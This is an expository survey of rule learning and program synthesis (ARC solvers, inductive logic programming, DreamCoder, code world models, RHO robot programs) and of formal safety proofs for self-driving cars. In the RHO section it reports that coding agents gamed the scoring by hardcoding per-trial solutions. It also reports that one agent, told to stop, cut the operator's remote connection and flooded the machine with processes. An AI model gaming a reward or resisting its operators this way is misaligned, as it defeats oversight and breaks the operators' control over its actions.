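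Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues also trained a classifier on the training tasks to recognise correct programs. On held-out tasks, it ranked a correct program above a wrong one more than 95% of the time. It changed the submission in 41% of the cases from the genetic search but had little effect on the score, which was 55.3 and 55.7 with two versions of the classifier and 55.5 without one.

The same classifier gained 4.4 tasks when it chose among programs that the model had written independently. It based its choice partly on how many programs agreed on an output. Agreement between independent programs is some evidence that they are right. Programs from a genetic search descend from the same one or two drafts, so they may agree because they inherited the same mistake.

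Checking programs against the examples works much better for rejecting them than for accepting them. Programs that failed to reproduce all the examples gave the right test output in at most two cases in each set of 120 tasks, so a system that finds no fitting program has good reason to report that it has no answer. When a system did find a fitting program, it was right on at most 68 of 106 tasks (64%).

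### How many examples a guarantee needs

Learning theory can show how many examples would be enough to rule out bad programs. Suppose a rule gives the wrong answer on more than a share $\varepsilon$ of all inputs. The probability that it fits one randomly chosen example is less than $1-\varepsilon$, and the probability that it fits $m$ independent examples is less than $(1-\varepsilon)^m$, which is at most $e^{-\varepsilon m}$. If a language can express $|H|$ different rules, the probability that any bad one among them fits all the examples is less than $|H|\,e^{-\varepsilon m}$. To keep this below a small number $\delta$, it is enough that

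$$m \geq \frac{\ln|H| + \ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

This is known as the Occam bound. With that many examples, there is a probability of at least $1-\delta$ that *every* fitting rule is right on at least a fraction $1-\varepsilon$ of new inputs, so the system can choose any of them.

Suppose a program consists of ten choices among the 91 functions. There are $91^{10}$ such programs, or about $4 \times 10^{19}$. For 90% accuracy ($\varepsilon = 0.1$) with 95% confidence ($\delta = 0.05$), the bound gives

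$$m \geq \frac{10 \ln 91 + \ln 20}{0.1} = \frac{45.1 + 3.0}{0.1} \approx 481$$

Each ARC puzzle gives two to five examples. The bound would require 30 even if someone had only one rule in mind before seeing the examples ($|H| = 1$). A rule that is wrong on 10% of inputs has a 59% chance of fitting five random examples.

Program length affects the number of examples more than library size does. Using Hodel's 160 functions instead of 91 raises the number of examples from 481 to 537, while each further choice among 91 functions adds 45. The real number of possible programs is larger than this calculation assumes, because functions take arguments such as colours and directions.

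The bound is a worst case, and people manage with fewer examples. One reason is that a puzzle's author picks examples to make the rule clear, rather than at random. An output grid can also contain hundreds of cells, so a badly wrong program usually fails on the first example. The programs hardest to rule out are those that agree with the true rule on most inputs, such as "leftmost" when the true rule is "largest" and the largest shape is usually on the left.

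Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues also point to shared human expectations. Countless programs can reproduce a puzzle's examples, but people tend to settle on the same one because they find certain rules more natural. The bound does not account for this because it treats every program in the language alike.

The same researchers also used their method where data is plentiful, to evolve programs that correct errors in a simulated quantum computer. They had 600,000 cases for training, 200,000 for validation and 200,000 for the final test. One program had an error rate of 4.18% on one final test set and 4.17% on another. With that much data, a program that does well only by luck is unlikely to be selected.

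However, all the cases came from the same simulated machine with the same level of noise. The Occam bound likewise assumes that new inputs come from the same distribution as the examples. If the distribution shifts, the bound guarantees nothing, even with 481 examples. An ARC puzzle's designer chooses the test grid as deliberately as the examples, and may make it larger or add a situation that the examples only hint at.

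### Short programs as a guide

A common way to choose among programs that fit the examples is to prefer the simplest. The bound gives some support for this. If a language has only 91 one-function programs, 75 examples are enough to rule out the bad ones, because so few programs could fit by luck. A short program that fits is therefore less likely to fit by luck than a long one. But the true rule may still be long, in which case a search limited to short programs will find either nothing or a wrong program.

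Case and Danger built AlexNot around this preference. The system looks for the programs that compress the examples best, meaning short programs that leave few errors to correct. It generates programs by evolutionary search, uses hand-written pattern matchers to guide the search towards promising ones, and contains no neural network.

AlexNot scored 13.33% on the ARC-AGI-2 public evaluation tasks, equivalent to 16 of the 120, using about 30 seconds of processor time per task. This is impressive because the set's designers had removed the puzzles that brute force could solve. The genetic searches without a language model had solved nothing, so the result also suggests that a search needs some guide and that people can write one by hand.

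The result is less clear as a test of simplicity, because the pattern matchers and the search also contributed to the score, and the score alone can't separate their effects from the effect of preferring short programs. CompressARC, another system built on the same principle, trains a small neural network on one puzzle at a time. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the contest, reports that CompressARC scored 20 to 34% on ARC-AGI-1 and about 4% on ARC-AGI-2. These systems show that some puzzles can be solved with very little training data by preferring compact descriptions, but both solved only a small share of ARC-AGI-2.

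AlexNot may be more useful when combined with a neural system. Case and Danger combined it with NVARC, the neural system that won in 2025, and scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard. According to ARC Prize (2025), NVARC had scored 24.03% on the private tasks. The two scores come from different sets of tasks, so the difference of about seven points is only a rough estimate of AlexNot's contribution.

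Simplicity is also hard to measure by program length, because the length depends on the language. A rule that colours every hole red takes a line or two if the language has the `holes` function. Otherwise, the program must find the background regions, discard those that touch the edge, and colour the rest. In a different language, a different rule might be the shortest. A theorem limits the difference in length between any two general-purpose languages to a fixed amount, but for programs of ten lines, that amount can be larger than the whole program. Choosing the shortest program therefore relies on the judgement of whoever chose the language's functions.

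### The simpler rules behind human mistakes

People seem to share the preference for simple rules, and it sometimes misleads them. LeGris and colleagues studied wrong answers that more than 1,700 people gave to ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. For each wrong answer, they gave a language model a correct program and had it change up to eight lines so that the program would produce the person's answer. They then ran the edited programs and discarded any that didn't reproduce the answer, allowing for one or two wrong cells in larger grids. After removing slips such as a single misplaced cell, they had programs for 49% of the wrong attempts.

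In one puzzle, the correct program tries eight rotations and reflections of a framed picture and picks the one that matches some coloured cells around it. Two of the most common wrong answers came from applying one fixed reflection or rotation instead. Doing so makes 14 lines of the program unnecessary.

Such shortcuts were typical. On the tasks with hand-written solutions, the programs for people's mistakes were on average 19.1% shorter than the correct ones. Some of this difference comes from the method, which can replace or remove lines but can't make a program longer. As a control, LeGris and colleagues ran the same procedure with the correct answer as its target, and those programs were only 5.2% shorter. The method will also miss mistakes in which people invented a rule more complicated than the true one, and the control can't correct for this.

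The study is good evidence that people oversimplify, but weak evidence about whether to choose the simplest program that fits the examples. The true rule was usually longer than the mistaken one, but most of the mistaken rules did not fit the examples. Only 1.7% of the modelled mistakes corresponded to programs that reproduced every example, and another 20.9% to programs that reproduced some. A solver that checked every example would have rejected more than 98% of these mistakes, however short the programs were. A better test would compare the lengths of right and wrong programs that fit the examples for the same task.

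Some wrong rules fit the first few examples and fail on a later one. In one puzzle, the solver must colour the least common shape red and all the others blue. The most frequent mistake was to colour the rightmost shape red, which works for the first two examples but fails on the third. On the tasks with hand-written solutions, 41% of the mistakes that fit only some of the examples fit the ones at the start of the list and failed later. People may have stopped checking too early. Puzzle designers may also have put easier examples first, so that a rule that ignores a later complication still fits the early ones.

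Nearly half of the modelled mistakes involved using the wrong feature of the grid, such as choosing the rightmost shape, or using a fixed colour where the program should have worked one out. A programmer writing a rule by hand can make the same mistake. A fixed colour in the code is an unstated condition that causes no trouble until a grid uses a different colour.

Language models made similar mistakes, but the more accurate models' mistakes fitted the examples more often. GPT-OSS-120B, set to use little reasoning, solved 25% of the tasks. Of the mistakes that LeGris and colleagues could model, 3.0% fitted all the examples and 20.2% fitted some. For Qwen3.5-27B, which solved 81%, the figures were 6.7% and 40.0%. Checking answers against the examples therefore catches a smaller share of mistakes when the solver is stronger.

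## Learning rules from data or having a language model write them

An ARC solver gets two to five examples and can't get more. Other domains offer hundreds of examples, or a simulator for running experiments, so a computer is more likely to find a rule there without a person writing it. It may search for a logical rule that explains the examples, build up its own programming language as it solves problems, or use a language model to write code. In each case people still provide something, such as a vocabulary, some basic functions or a score to maximise, and their choices affect how well the resulting rules work under distribution shift.

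### Inductive logic programming

Researchers have worked on inductive logic programming (ILP), the search for logical rules that explain examples, since around 1990. A person supplies background knowledge $B$, a set of positive examples $E^{+}$ and a set of negative examples $E^{-}$. The computer looks for a hypothesis $H$, made of one or more rules, such that

$$B \cup H \models e \ \text{ for every } e \in E^{+}, \qquad B \cup H \not\models e \ \text{ for every } e \in E^{-}$$

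The symbol $\models$ means "entails". Together with the background knowledge, the hypothesis must imply every positive example and none of the negative ones.

Suppose the background knowledge covers two families. Ann is Beth's parent, and Beth is Carl's mother. Dev is Ella's parent, and Ella is Finn's mother. Every mother is a parent. The positive examples are that Ann is Carl's grandparent and that Dev is Finn's grandparent. The negative examples are that Ann is Beth's grandparent and that Beth is Carl's grandparent.

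| X is a grandparent of Y if... | Positive examples implied | Negative examples implied |
|---|---|---|
| X is a parent of Y | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| X is a parent of somebody | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| X is a parent of Z, and Z is a parent of Y | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| X is a parent of Z, and Z is the mother of Y | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 |

Both rules that link two people through a third satisfy the definition, but the one with "mother" misses every grandparent on the father's side. One more positive example, in which the third person is a father, would exclude it.

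A list of the two positive examples also satisfies the definition, although it doesn't cover any other family. ILP systems usually avoid such lists by preferring short hypotheses, but this works only with enough data. The correct rule contains three basic statements, called atoms, and the list contains one atom per example, so the rule is shorter only when there are at least four positive examples.

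The number of possible rules also grows quickly. With two relations and three variables, there are 18 possible conditions and 171 rules that use one or two of them. With ten relations and up to three conditions per rule, there are 121,575 rules. People therefore tell the system which relations and forms of rule to consider, a restriction known as the language bias.

A rule can be far more general if it is written in a suitable language. For example, if the language allows recursion, meaning a rule can refer to itself, two rules define "ancestor" for any number of generations: a parent is an ancestor, and a parent of an ancestor is an ancestor. Without recursion, the system needs a separate rule for each number of generations and has none for families with more generations than those in its data.

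### Learning rules from misread pictures

Classical ILP needs its facts in logical form. *FFNSL* (Cunnington, Law and colleagues, 2021) gets them from a neural network already trained to recognise playing cards, digits or plants. It then learns the program without retraining the network, whereas DeepProbLog trains the network using a fixed program.

Since the network makes mistakes, some of the examples are false, and no sensible rule will fit them all. FFNSL gives each example a penalty based on the network's confidence and looks for the hypothesis with the lowest cost:

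$$\text{cost}(H) = |H| + \sum_{e \text{ not explained by } H} \text{penalty}(e)$$

Here $|H|$ is the length of the hypothesis in atoms. Suppose a rule of 4 atoms explains every example but one, while a rule of 12 atoms explains them all by making a special exception. If the network was 96% confident about the odd example, the penalty for missing it is 96, and the longer rule wins because its total is lower, at 12 against 100. If the confidence was only 5%, the shorter rule wins, at 9 against 12.

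This works well if the network's confidence reflects its accuracy, but after a shift it often does not. An ordinary network trained on standard playing cards identified only 7% of the cards in a Captain America deck, yet it was at least 95% confident in 96% of its answers. Cunnington and colleagues therefore also tried a network designed to express uncertainty, which was about as inaccurate on that deck but was at least 95% confident in only 10% of its answers.

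They tested the method on four kinds of task. One is a card game in which four players each play a card, and the highest card of the first player's suit wins. The Sudoku task is to decide whether a grid is valid. The crop task is to predict the quality of a harvest from a plant's location, species and health, and the indoor task is to group rooms into broader categories such as "home". For each task, they replaced a growing share of the training pictures with altered ones.

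| Task | Alteration | Network's accuracy, normal and altered | Altered share at which learned rules began to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game | Other decks, some on confusing backgrounds | Very high, 7% (Captain America) | Above 90% |
| Sudoku, 9×9 | Digits rotated by 90° | 99%, 11% | About 95% |
| Crop yield | Changed colours | 83%, 32% | Above 90% |
| Indoor scenes | Blurred, recoloured and upside down | 87%, 11% | Above 50% |

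For comparison, the researchers gave the same network's output to random forests, which combine many decision trees, and to further neural networks. In the card game, these models needed about 100 times as much data to come close to FFNSL's rules. With the same amount of data as FFNSL and nearly all the cards from another deck, they were about 40% accurate, compared with roughly 70 to 100% for FFNSL's rules.

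This robustness arises partly because the correct examples all support the same short rule, while the false ones contradict one another. Some misread cards also do no harm because the winner is the same as with the correct cards.

These scores measure the learned rule on correct symbols. The complete system, which also has to read altered pictures in use, did less well. In the card game, it beat the other methods trained on equal data at every level of shift for one deck, but only up to about 80% shift for a deck on confusing backgrounds. Beyond that, the other methods did better by mostly predicting that player 1 would win, which happened in 38.6% of the test games. In the 9×9 Sudoku task, the complete system got most of the altered grids wrong. A rule can thus be learned well from heavily shifted training data and still fail in use because of grounding errors.

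The Sudoku task also shows how much the background knowledge contributed. FFNSL received the layout of rows, columns and blocks, and had 2,350 candidate rules to choose from, three of which are needed to define an invalid grid. By the Occam bound, about 263 error-free examples are enough to pick three rules with 90% accuracy and 95% confidence. FFNSL had 320 examples, some of them wrong. The random forest failed on 9×9 grids even with 32,000 examples, but it did about as well as FFNSL when Cunnington and colleagues gave it information on whether digits shared a row, column or block.

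The forest had an advantage in that comparison because it got even more help than FFNSL did. On 4×4 grids, FFNSL also beat the other methods with much less knowledge of the layout, until 90% of the digits were rotated. FFNSL therefore did not depend entirely on the hints, though they made the larger problem tractable.

### How much people still write

*A Survey of Neurosymbolic Answer Set Programming* (Rader and Russo, 2025) reviews 23 systems that combine neural networks with answer set programming (ASP), the logic language that FFNSL uses. An ASP rule can include a default, such as "the move succeeds unless something prevents it", so the language suits the kind of reasoning McCarthy proposed.

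Of the 23 systems, 11 use rules that people wrote in full. Another six learn rules but rely heavily on background knowledge, and most need a hand-written template for the rules. The remaining six generate all their rules, mostly with language models, although the prompts often contain solved examples that provide some of the same knowledge.

Rader and Russo give a typical template for learning to add two handwritten digits. The rule must relate two digits to a number from 0 to 18, the number may equal either a digit or the sum of two digits, and the rule may have at most three variables. Because the template already contains addition, the system has little to discover. Some tests also include subtraction and multiplication as distractors, but the options are still very few compared with all possible functions.

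Learning the rule and the symbols together is harder still. NSIL, which does this, scored 98% on sums of two digits but 8% on sums of three. NeuralFastLAS scored 93% on sums of three but can learn only a narrower class of rules. In the four-player card game, NSIL did no better than guessing, because between 800,000 and 5 million combinations of cards are compatible with a given winner. FFNSL avoids this problem by starting with a network already trained on labelled cards.

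Faster rule learners may also express fewer kinds of rules. ILASP, one of the two rule learners behind FFNSL, can invent new relations and learn recursive rules. FastLAS, the other, can handle much larger searches but lacks some of these abilities, so it may be unable to find the general rule for "ancestor", which is recursive.

### DreamCoder

ILP systems search in a language that someone has fixed in advance. *DreamCoder* (2020) describes a system that extends its own language. It starts with a set of basic functions and a collection of tasks, each with examples, and repeats three phases:

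1. While "awake", it tries programs on each task, beginning with those that are simplest in its current language, and keeps any that reproduce the examples.
2. In "abstraction sleep", it looks for fragments that recur in its solutions, including fragments that appear only after it rewrites a program in an equivalent form. It turns the most useful ones into new functions.
3. In "dreaming sleep", it runs random programs to create practice tasks with known solutions. It uses them to train a neural network that predicts which functions a task is likely to need, and this network guides the next waking phase.

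A fragment is useful if making it a named function reduces the total length of the programs, including the function's definition. Suppose a fragment of five symbols appears in three programs. Writing it out each time takes 15 symbols, while defining it once and calling it three times takes 5 + 3 = 8. If it appeared in only one program, the new function would increase the total from 5 to 6.

New functions also make later searches shallower. If a solution takes nine steps and there are ten functions, there are a billion sequences of that length. If one new function reduces the solution to three steps, there are only $11^3 = 1{,}331$ sequences to try.

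The system worked well in several of its eight original domains. On lists of numbers, it started with general operations such as applying a function to each item, then learned to find the maximum and eventually to sort. In a drawing task, it learned functions for drawing polygons with any number of sides and for repeating a shape around a centre.

DreamCoder did much worse on ARC. In *Neural networks for abstraction and reasoning*, Bober-Irizar and Banerjee (2024) gave it a language of 77 hand-written functions and an hour of processor time per task. They compared it with Icecuber, the brute-force program that won the 2020 ARC contest with 142 hand-written functions.

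| ARC-AGI-1 | Easier set, of 400 | Harder set, of 400 |
|---|---|---|
| DreamCoder: found a fitting program | 75 | 23 |
| DreamCoder: solved the task | 70 | 18 |
| Icecuber: solved the task | 209 | 160 |

Icecuber's score on the harder set is somewhat inflated, because its programmer designed its functions after solving 100 of those tasks by hand. The gap on the easier set is still very large.

The result is weaker evidence against learned languages than it looks, because DreamCoder went through only one cycle in this test and never had a second waking phase to use the functions it invented. Its score mostly reflects the 77 hand-written functions and the network that guided the search. In a separate test with several cycles, the network almost doubled the number of easier tasks solved, but the invented functions added only a few more.

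Bober-Irizar and Banerjee suggest that their 77 functions were already so powerful that DreamCoder could build little more from them. ARC's variety probably mattered too, since reusing fragments helps little if each task has a different rule. Later cycles sometimes lowered the score. DreamCoder favoured its new functions because earlier solutions had used them often, so it used them where a simpler function would have worked, and more of the programs that fit the examples failed the test.

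People also had to adjust the dreams. At first, random programs produced practice tasks too complicated and ambiguous for a person to solve, and the network learned nothing useful from them. Limiting the programs to a depth of three functions fixed this.

### World models written as code

A language model knows many programming languages and some common rules of the world, so it needs neither a template nor a library built from scratch. Many of the language-model systems that Rader and Russo cover write a new program for each question, which translates that question into logic but doesn't give a rule for the whole domain. One of them, CLM-ASP, answered questions about the positions of objects. Its developers tuned it on questions with up to five reasoning steps, and it scored 80% on questions with one step, 65% with five and 1% with fifteen. Most of its errors came from miscopying rules in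 the prompt. [LLM]+ASP, which kept hand-written rules and used a language model only to extract facts, still scored 88% with ten steps. These systems used language models that are now old, but the comparison shows the advantage of keeping rules fixed as problems get longer.

A world model in code is such a fixed rule. It is a program that predicts the next state of an environment from the current state $s$ and an action $a$:

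$$s' = f(s, a)$$

In WorldCoder, which Hao Tang, Darren Key and Kevin Ellis introduced in 2024, an agent explores a simple environment while a language model writes $f$ in Python. The program must reproduce every change the agent has seen. It must also be optimistic, meaning that it predicts at least one way to reach the goal. The agent tries that plan, and if it fails, the next version of the program must account for the failure. In grid worlds, WorldCoder needed far less experience than deep reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network by trial and error. It could also adapt to a new environment by editing its old code.

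A single program is awkward for a world with many objects and some randomness. PoE-World, which Ellis and other colleagues published in 2025, combines many small programs instead. One might predict that a ball bounces off a wall, another that a player falls when there is no floor. Each program $i$ gives a probability for the next state, and the system learns a weight $\theta_i$ for it:

$$p(s' \mid s, a) \propto \prod_i p_i(s' \mid s, a)^{\theta_i}$$

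PoE-World gives a low weight to any program that predicts badly, so that program has little effect. It learned models of the Atari games Pong and Montezuma's Revenge from short demonstrations, and these models also worked on altered levels it had not seen. But it received lists of objects and their positions, so the experiment did not test whether it could ground its symbols in pixels.

In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind applied a similar idea to board and card games. A language model reads a game's rules and some sample play, then writes a Python program, which the researchers call a Code World Model, that lists the legal moves and computes their results. An ordinary search algorithm uses the program to choose moves. The researchers tested the method on ten games, four of them newly invented. It matched or beat Gemini 2.5 Pro choosing moves directly in nine of the ten.

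In these experiments, people had still written the rules, but in English. Sample games may leave out rare situations. If nobody castles in a set of chess games, a program with no castling rule passes every test based on those games. The written rules can fill this gap if the language model translates them correctly, but a robot in a kitchen has no such rulebook.

### RHO

Language models can also write programs that choose actions directly. In *Multimodal LLM-Assisted Evolutionary Search for Programmatic Control Policies*, Hu et al. (2026) evolved readable control programs without a predefined domain-specific language. On two standard control tasks, the programs performed about as well as neural networks trained with PPO, a common reinforcement learning method.

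*RHO* (Elmaaroufi, Svegliato and colleagues, 2026) uses a coding agent such as Codex to write programs that control robot arms. The agent starts with a simple set of program files, edits them, runs the program in a simulator, reads the error messages, and submits a new version. RHO accepts the new version if it earns more reward than its predecessor on a very small batch of practice trials. It also keeps programs that are best on only some of the trials, because the final program may descend from one of them. After the search, the robot runs the finished program without a language model to correct it.

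People still provide the reward and the basic functions for finding objects, planning a grasp and moving the arm. Some of these functions are neural networks. The agent writes everything that connects the functions.

RHO was trained on ten starting positions for each of the seven simulated tasks in Robosuite, then tested on 100 per task. The table compares it with CaP-Agent0, a system in which language models write and correct the code during each trial, using up to 66 calls.

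| Successes in 100 trials | RHO | CaP-Agent0 |
|---|---|---|
| Lift a cube | 98 | 97 |
| Stack cubes | 98 | 98 |
| Restack cubes | 54 | 89 |
| Fit a nut on a peg | 1 | 0 |
| Wipe up a spill | 100 | 100 |
| Lift a pot with two arms | 53 | 74 |
| Pass an object between arms | 86 | 20 |
| All tasks | 70.0% | 68.3% |

Overall, RHO and CaP-Agent0 tie, because RHO's better score comes entirely from passing objects between arms, and it did clearly worse on two other tasks. But CaP-Agent0 scored only 24% when it wrote its code in one attempt without feedback, which is closer to the conditions under which RHO's program ran. RHO received its feedback beforehand, during a search that cost $2,821 in model use.

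RHO's program succeeded on 49 of the 70 practice trials, also 70%, so it had not merely fitted those starting positions. New positions in a known task are a mild shift, and LIBERO-PRO is a harder test that either swaps the positions of objects or changes the description of the task. RHO practised only on the original versions and succeeded in 45.0% of 3,000 altered trials, compared with 18.2% for CaP-Agent0. Two neural networks that turn camera images and instructions directly into movements, $\pi_{0.5}$ and OpenVLA, scored 12.8% and 0%, although their training had included demonstrations of the original tasks.

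RHO therefore generalised much better than the alternatives but still failed more often than it succeeded. The comparison with the two networks is good evidence that a program built from general functions can handle changes that imitation learning cannot. The comparison with CaP-Agent0 is less fair, because RHO had practised on closely related tasks.

The finished programs contain many checks that a human programmer might have added only after an accident. The strongest program rejects detected objects of implausible size, compares the results of two vision tools, tests whether the arm can reach a grasp before trying it, and looks again afterwards to see if the grasp worked. Each check makes an unstated condition explicit. Other conditions remain implicit in the thresholds, which the agent tuned to the simulator. All the tests were simulated, and Elmaaroufi and colleagues expect that engineers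 would have to tune the thresholds again for a real robot.

Agents could also score well in the search by cheating. In early runs, they wrote fixed solutions for individual trials, much like listing the known grandparents instead of learning a rule for who is a grandparent. When the researchers told one agent to stop, it cut off the operator's remote connection and overloaded the computer with copies of a process. The researchers then separated the agent from the scoring code and limited what it could access.

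*EmbodiedEvo* (2026) describes a coding agent that starts with four basic functions and saves useful routines as "skills" for later scenes. The agent's instructions include a warning that transfer to unseen scenes is unverified, which is sensible for any rule drawn from a single scene.

### Learning the primitives themselves

RHO's agent could have done little without functions for seeing and grasping. VADAR also writes new functions, but it builds them on five that people provide. *Learning to Theorize the World from Observation* (Baek, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents NEO, which learns its primitives from pairs of observations taken before and after a change, with no description of the change itself.

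NEO has a limited set of codes that mean nothing at first. Given a pair of "before" and "after" pictures, one network picks a code, and a second network applies that code's effect to the current state. They repeat this until the state matches the "after" picture. Because the same network applies the codes in every example, a code is most useful if it stands for a common change, such as one step to the left. Training favours short sequences of codes. It also requires every intermediate state to correspond to a possible observation, and NEO learned nothing without this requirement.

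To test transfer, NEO must infer a sequence of codes from one pair and get the right result when it applies them to a different starting point. The hidden changes are moves in four directions in a grid world, and multiplications by 2, 3, 5 or 7 in an arithmetic task. The training sequences had up to three changes and covered only a third of the possible combinations, and some changes never appeared alone. The table compares NEO with a network that uses a single code for the whole change.

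| Correct transfers | Known combinations | New combinations | Longer sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid: single code | 98% | 0% | 0% |
| Grid: NEO | 91% | 93% | 85% |
| Grid: NEO, 64 attempts | 97% | 98% | 91% |
| Arithmetic: single code | 67% | 0% | 1% |
| Arithmetic: NEO | 79% | 35% | 4% |
| Arithmetic: NEO, 1,024 attempts | 81% | 76% | 52% |

The single-code network did well on changes it had seen and failed completely on new ones, while NEO could recombine the parts. In arithmetic, NEO had apparently learned the right primitives but often could not find the right sequence. For example, to get from 73 to 273,750, it has to multiply by 5 four times and by 3 and 2 once each. Sampling many sequences and taking a majority vote helped a great deal.

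People still chose the number of codes, a pretrained network for encoding the observations, and the penalty for long sequences, which mattered most. With 36 codes available, a stronger penalty reduced transfer to new grid combinations from 98% to 16%, because NEO shortened its explanations by treating pairs of moves, such as "left, then down", as single primitives.

These worlds are small and synthetic. The codes have no names, and Baek and colleagues acknowledge that the codes may not correspond to human concepts or real causes. If a code works in training but fails later, a programmer can't find out why by reading its definition, which is possible with RHO's Python.

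### Biases in the data and the search space

One objection to learning rules is that it only makes the human author's assumptions less visible, because learned rules reflect the biases of their data and search space. The grandparent rule that works only through mothers comes from biased data, and the template for addition already contains most of the answer. Restricting a program's form can also introduce a harmful bias. In RHO's experiments, the open model Qwen3.6-27B's robot program scored 35.0% when the model could write freely and 18.1% when it had to write a finite state machine, a program that moves between a fixed set of states.

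But a learner with no bias could not generalise. It would have no reason to prefer the rule for grandparents to a list of known cases, since both fit the examples. The practical question is whether people can choose a suitable bias more easily than they can write the rule. In Sudoku, the two are almost equally easy. For a robot's grasp, an engineer may know that size, position and reach matter without knowing which checks to combine or where to set the thresholds. There, the search worked these out, which would have been slow to do by hand.

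Researchers can also measure the effect of a bias by changing it and running the search again, as the RHO and NEO experiments did. That is harder with a human expert, as McDermott found when XCON's experts swore they had told him everything. If the domain changes, a company can relearn its rules from new data instead of rewriting them by hand, although somebody must collect and label that data.

Learning also partly addresses McCarthy's qualification problem. If the warehouse robot's records include whether the cardboard was damp, a rule learner can learn that damp boxes break even if no programmer thought of it. But if the records contain only the robot's original five symbols, the learner can at most detect that some lifts fail for no recorded reason.

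Rule learning also needs examples of failures. An accident as rare as Cruise's would probably be missing from the driving records, so a rule that did not account for it would still fit them perfectly.

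## Proving that rules are safe

A formal proof can rule out an accident that appears in nobody's records. It starts from a specification, which is a formal statement of what a system must do, and a list of assumptions. It then shows that the system meets the specification in every situation where the assumptions hold:

$$\text{for every situation } x:\quad A(x) \Rightarrow S(x)$$

Here $A$ stands for the assumptions and $S$ for the specification. The result covers situations that nobody has tested or imagined. If an assumption is false, the proof gives no guarantee, though the system may still happen to behave well. A correct proof therefore limits the risk:

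$$P(\text{specification violated}) \leq P(\text{some assumption false})$$

Someone still has to estimate the right-hand side, usually from data.

In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) of Mobileye, a driving-technology company, calculated that testing alone would take a very long time to give similar confidence in a self-driving car. Human drivers in the United States have about one fatal accident per million hours. The researchers assume that the public will want self-driving cars to be a thousand times safer, with one per billion hours. A billion-hour test at 30 mph would cover 30 billion miles. Even then, a car that averages one fatal accident per billion hours would have a 37% chance of completing the test without one. The test would have to start again after any change to the planning software.

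### A safe following distance

Their alternative, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), turns five common-sense rules of driving into mathematics. One is that a driver should not hit the car in front. For this rule, RSS gives a minimum gap between two cars travelling in the same direction:

$$d = \max\left(0,\; v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b_r} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_f}\right)$$

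The rear car has speed $v_r$, response time $\rho$ and maximum acceleration $a$, and it can always brake at a rate of at least $b_r$. The front car has speed $v_f$ and never brakes harder than $b_f$. The formula describes the worst case, in which the front car brakes at $b_f$, and the rear car accelerates at $a$ for the whole response time and then brakes at only $b_r$.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), the response time is 0.5 seconds, $a$ is 3 m/s², $b_r$ is 4 m/s² and $b_f$ is 8 m/s².

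| Part of the calculation | Distance |
|---|---|
| Rear car during the response time | 10.4 m |
| Rear car braking from 21.5 m/s | + 57.8 m |
| Front car braking from 20 m/s | − 25.0 m |
| Required gap | 43.2 m |

If overheated brakes or a wet road reduce the rear car's braking to 2 m/s², the theorem is still true but no longer applies to that car, which now needs 101 metres. If the car keeps the proven gap of 43 metres, it would, in the worst case, hit the stopped car at about 15 m/s (55 km/h).

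The proof works by induction. While the gap is safe, the rear car may drive without restriction. Once the gap becomes unsafe, the car must start braking within the response time and continue until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. The safe gap given by the formula is long enough for this response, so the cars cannot collide between one safe moment and the next, and therefore cannot collide at any time.

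RSS specifies that a car will not *cause* an accident, and if everyone followed the rules there would be no accidents. It does not guarantee that the car will never be in one, because a car surrounded by traffic on a motorway can't stop its neighbours from steering into it. Hasuo (2022) points out in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* that this specification also gives manufacturers a clear limit to their liability. Passengers may care more about whether a crash happens than about who is to blame.

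### A crash that the formula missed

Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) found in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* that the RSS formula can fail when the rear car has better brakes than the front car, because it accounts only for where the two cars stop. The work had funding from Intel, which owned Mobileye and employed Weast.

The formula fails if the two cars' braking rates in the example are swapped. If the rear car brakes at 8 m/s² and the front car at 4 m/s², the rear car stops after 39 metres and the front car after 50, so the formula gives a minimum gap of zero. But the rear car reacts late and gets 2.4 metres closer before it slows to the front car's speed. If it started one metre behind, it would hit the front car before either had stopped, even though that gap satisfies the formula.

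The original proof assumes that $b_r$ is smaller than $b_f$, but this assumption appears only in passing and is missing from the formal definition of a safe distance. An engineer who implemented the formula could therefore have relied on the assumption without knowing it. Hasuo lists the assumption explicitly and calls it crucial to the proof. Koopman and colleagues extended the formula to cover cases where the assumption does not hold.

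### Choosing the numbers

Even with the right formula, someone has to choose its parameters. The table shows how the required gap in the original example changes with these parameters.

| Change to the example | Required gap |
|---|---|
| None | 43 m |
| Front car can brake at 9.8 m/s² | 48 m |
| Response time is 1 second | 63 m |
| Front car could stop instantly | 68 m |
| Rear car can brake at only 2 m/s² | 101 m |

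A rear car can't know exactly how well the car ahead brakes. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that the proof no longer holds if the front car brakes harder than assumed. Assuming a very high braking limit would be safer but would make the car so cautious that traffic could not flow normally. They want regulators to set reasonable values, which could differ for wet or icy roads.

Koopman and colleagues calculated the gap needed between two cars at 25 m/s for many combinations of brakes and road surfaces, and the results ranged from 1.4 metres to 727 metres. A car that always kept the largest gap would be useless in summer traffic, but one that assumed a dry road could crash on ice. Two cars on the same road may also have different grip, since one can brake on a cleared track while the other's tyres are on ice beside it.

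They suggest dividing driving conditions into many small regions, such as flat dry roads or hills with patches of ice, and proving a safe distance for each. This allows shorter gaps in good weather. The remaining uncertainty is whether the car has identified its region correctly, so safety depends on another act of symbol grounding. Some events also fall outside every reasonable region, such as a falling boulder that could stop the front car faster than any brakes.

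Response time matters more as cars rely on outside computers. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) applies RSS to cars that run some of their driving functions on such computers. In the example, if the connection adds half a second to the response time, the safe gap grows by almost 20 metres.

*ScenePilot* (2026), which generates difficult traffic scenes for testing, calls the RSS distances intentionally conservative. It uses shorter distances based on physical limits, because many situations that break the RSS rules are still survivable.

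### Proofs that a computer checks

The first RSS proofs were written in ordinary mathematical prose, where a reader can miss an error. In *Slow Down, Move Over*, Strauss and Mitsch (2023) proved the rules for following and oncoming cars in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine computer decisions with continuous motion. They also proved that any shorter distance would lead to a crash in the worst case. Anyone who finds 43 metres too cautious would therefore have to change the assumptions.

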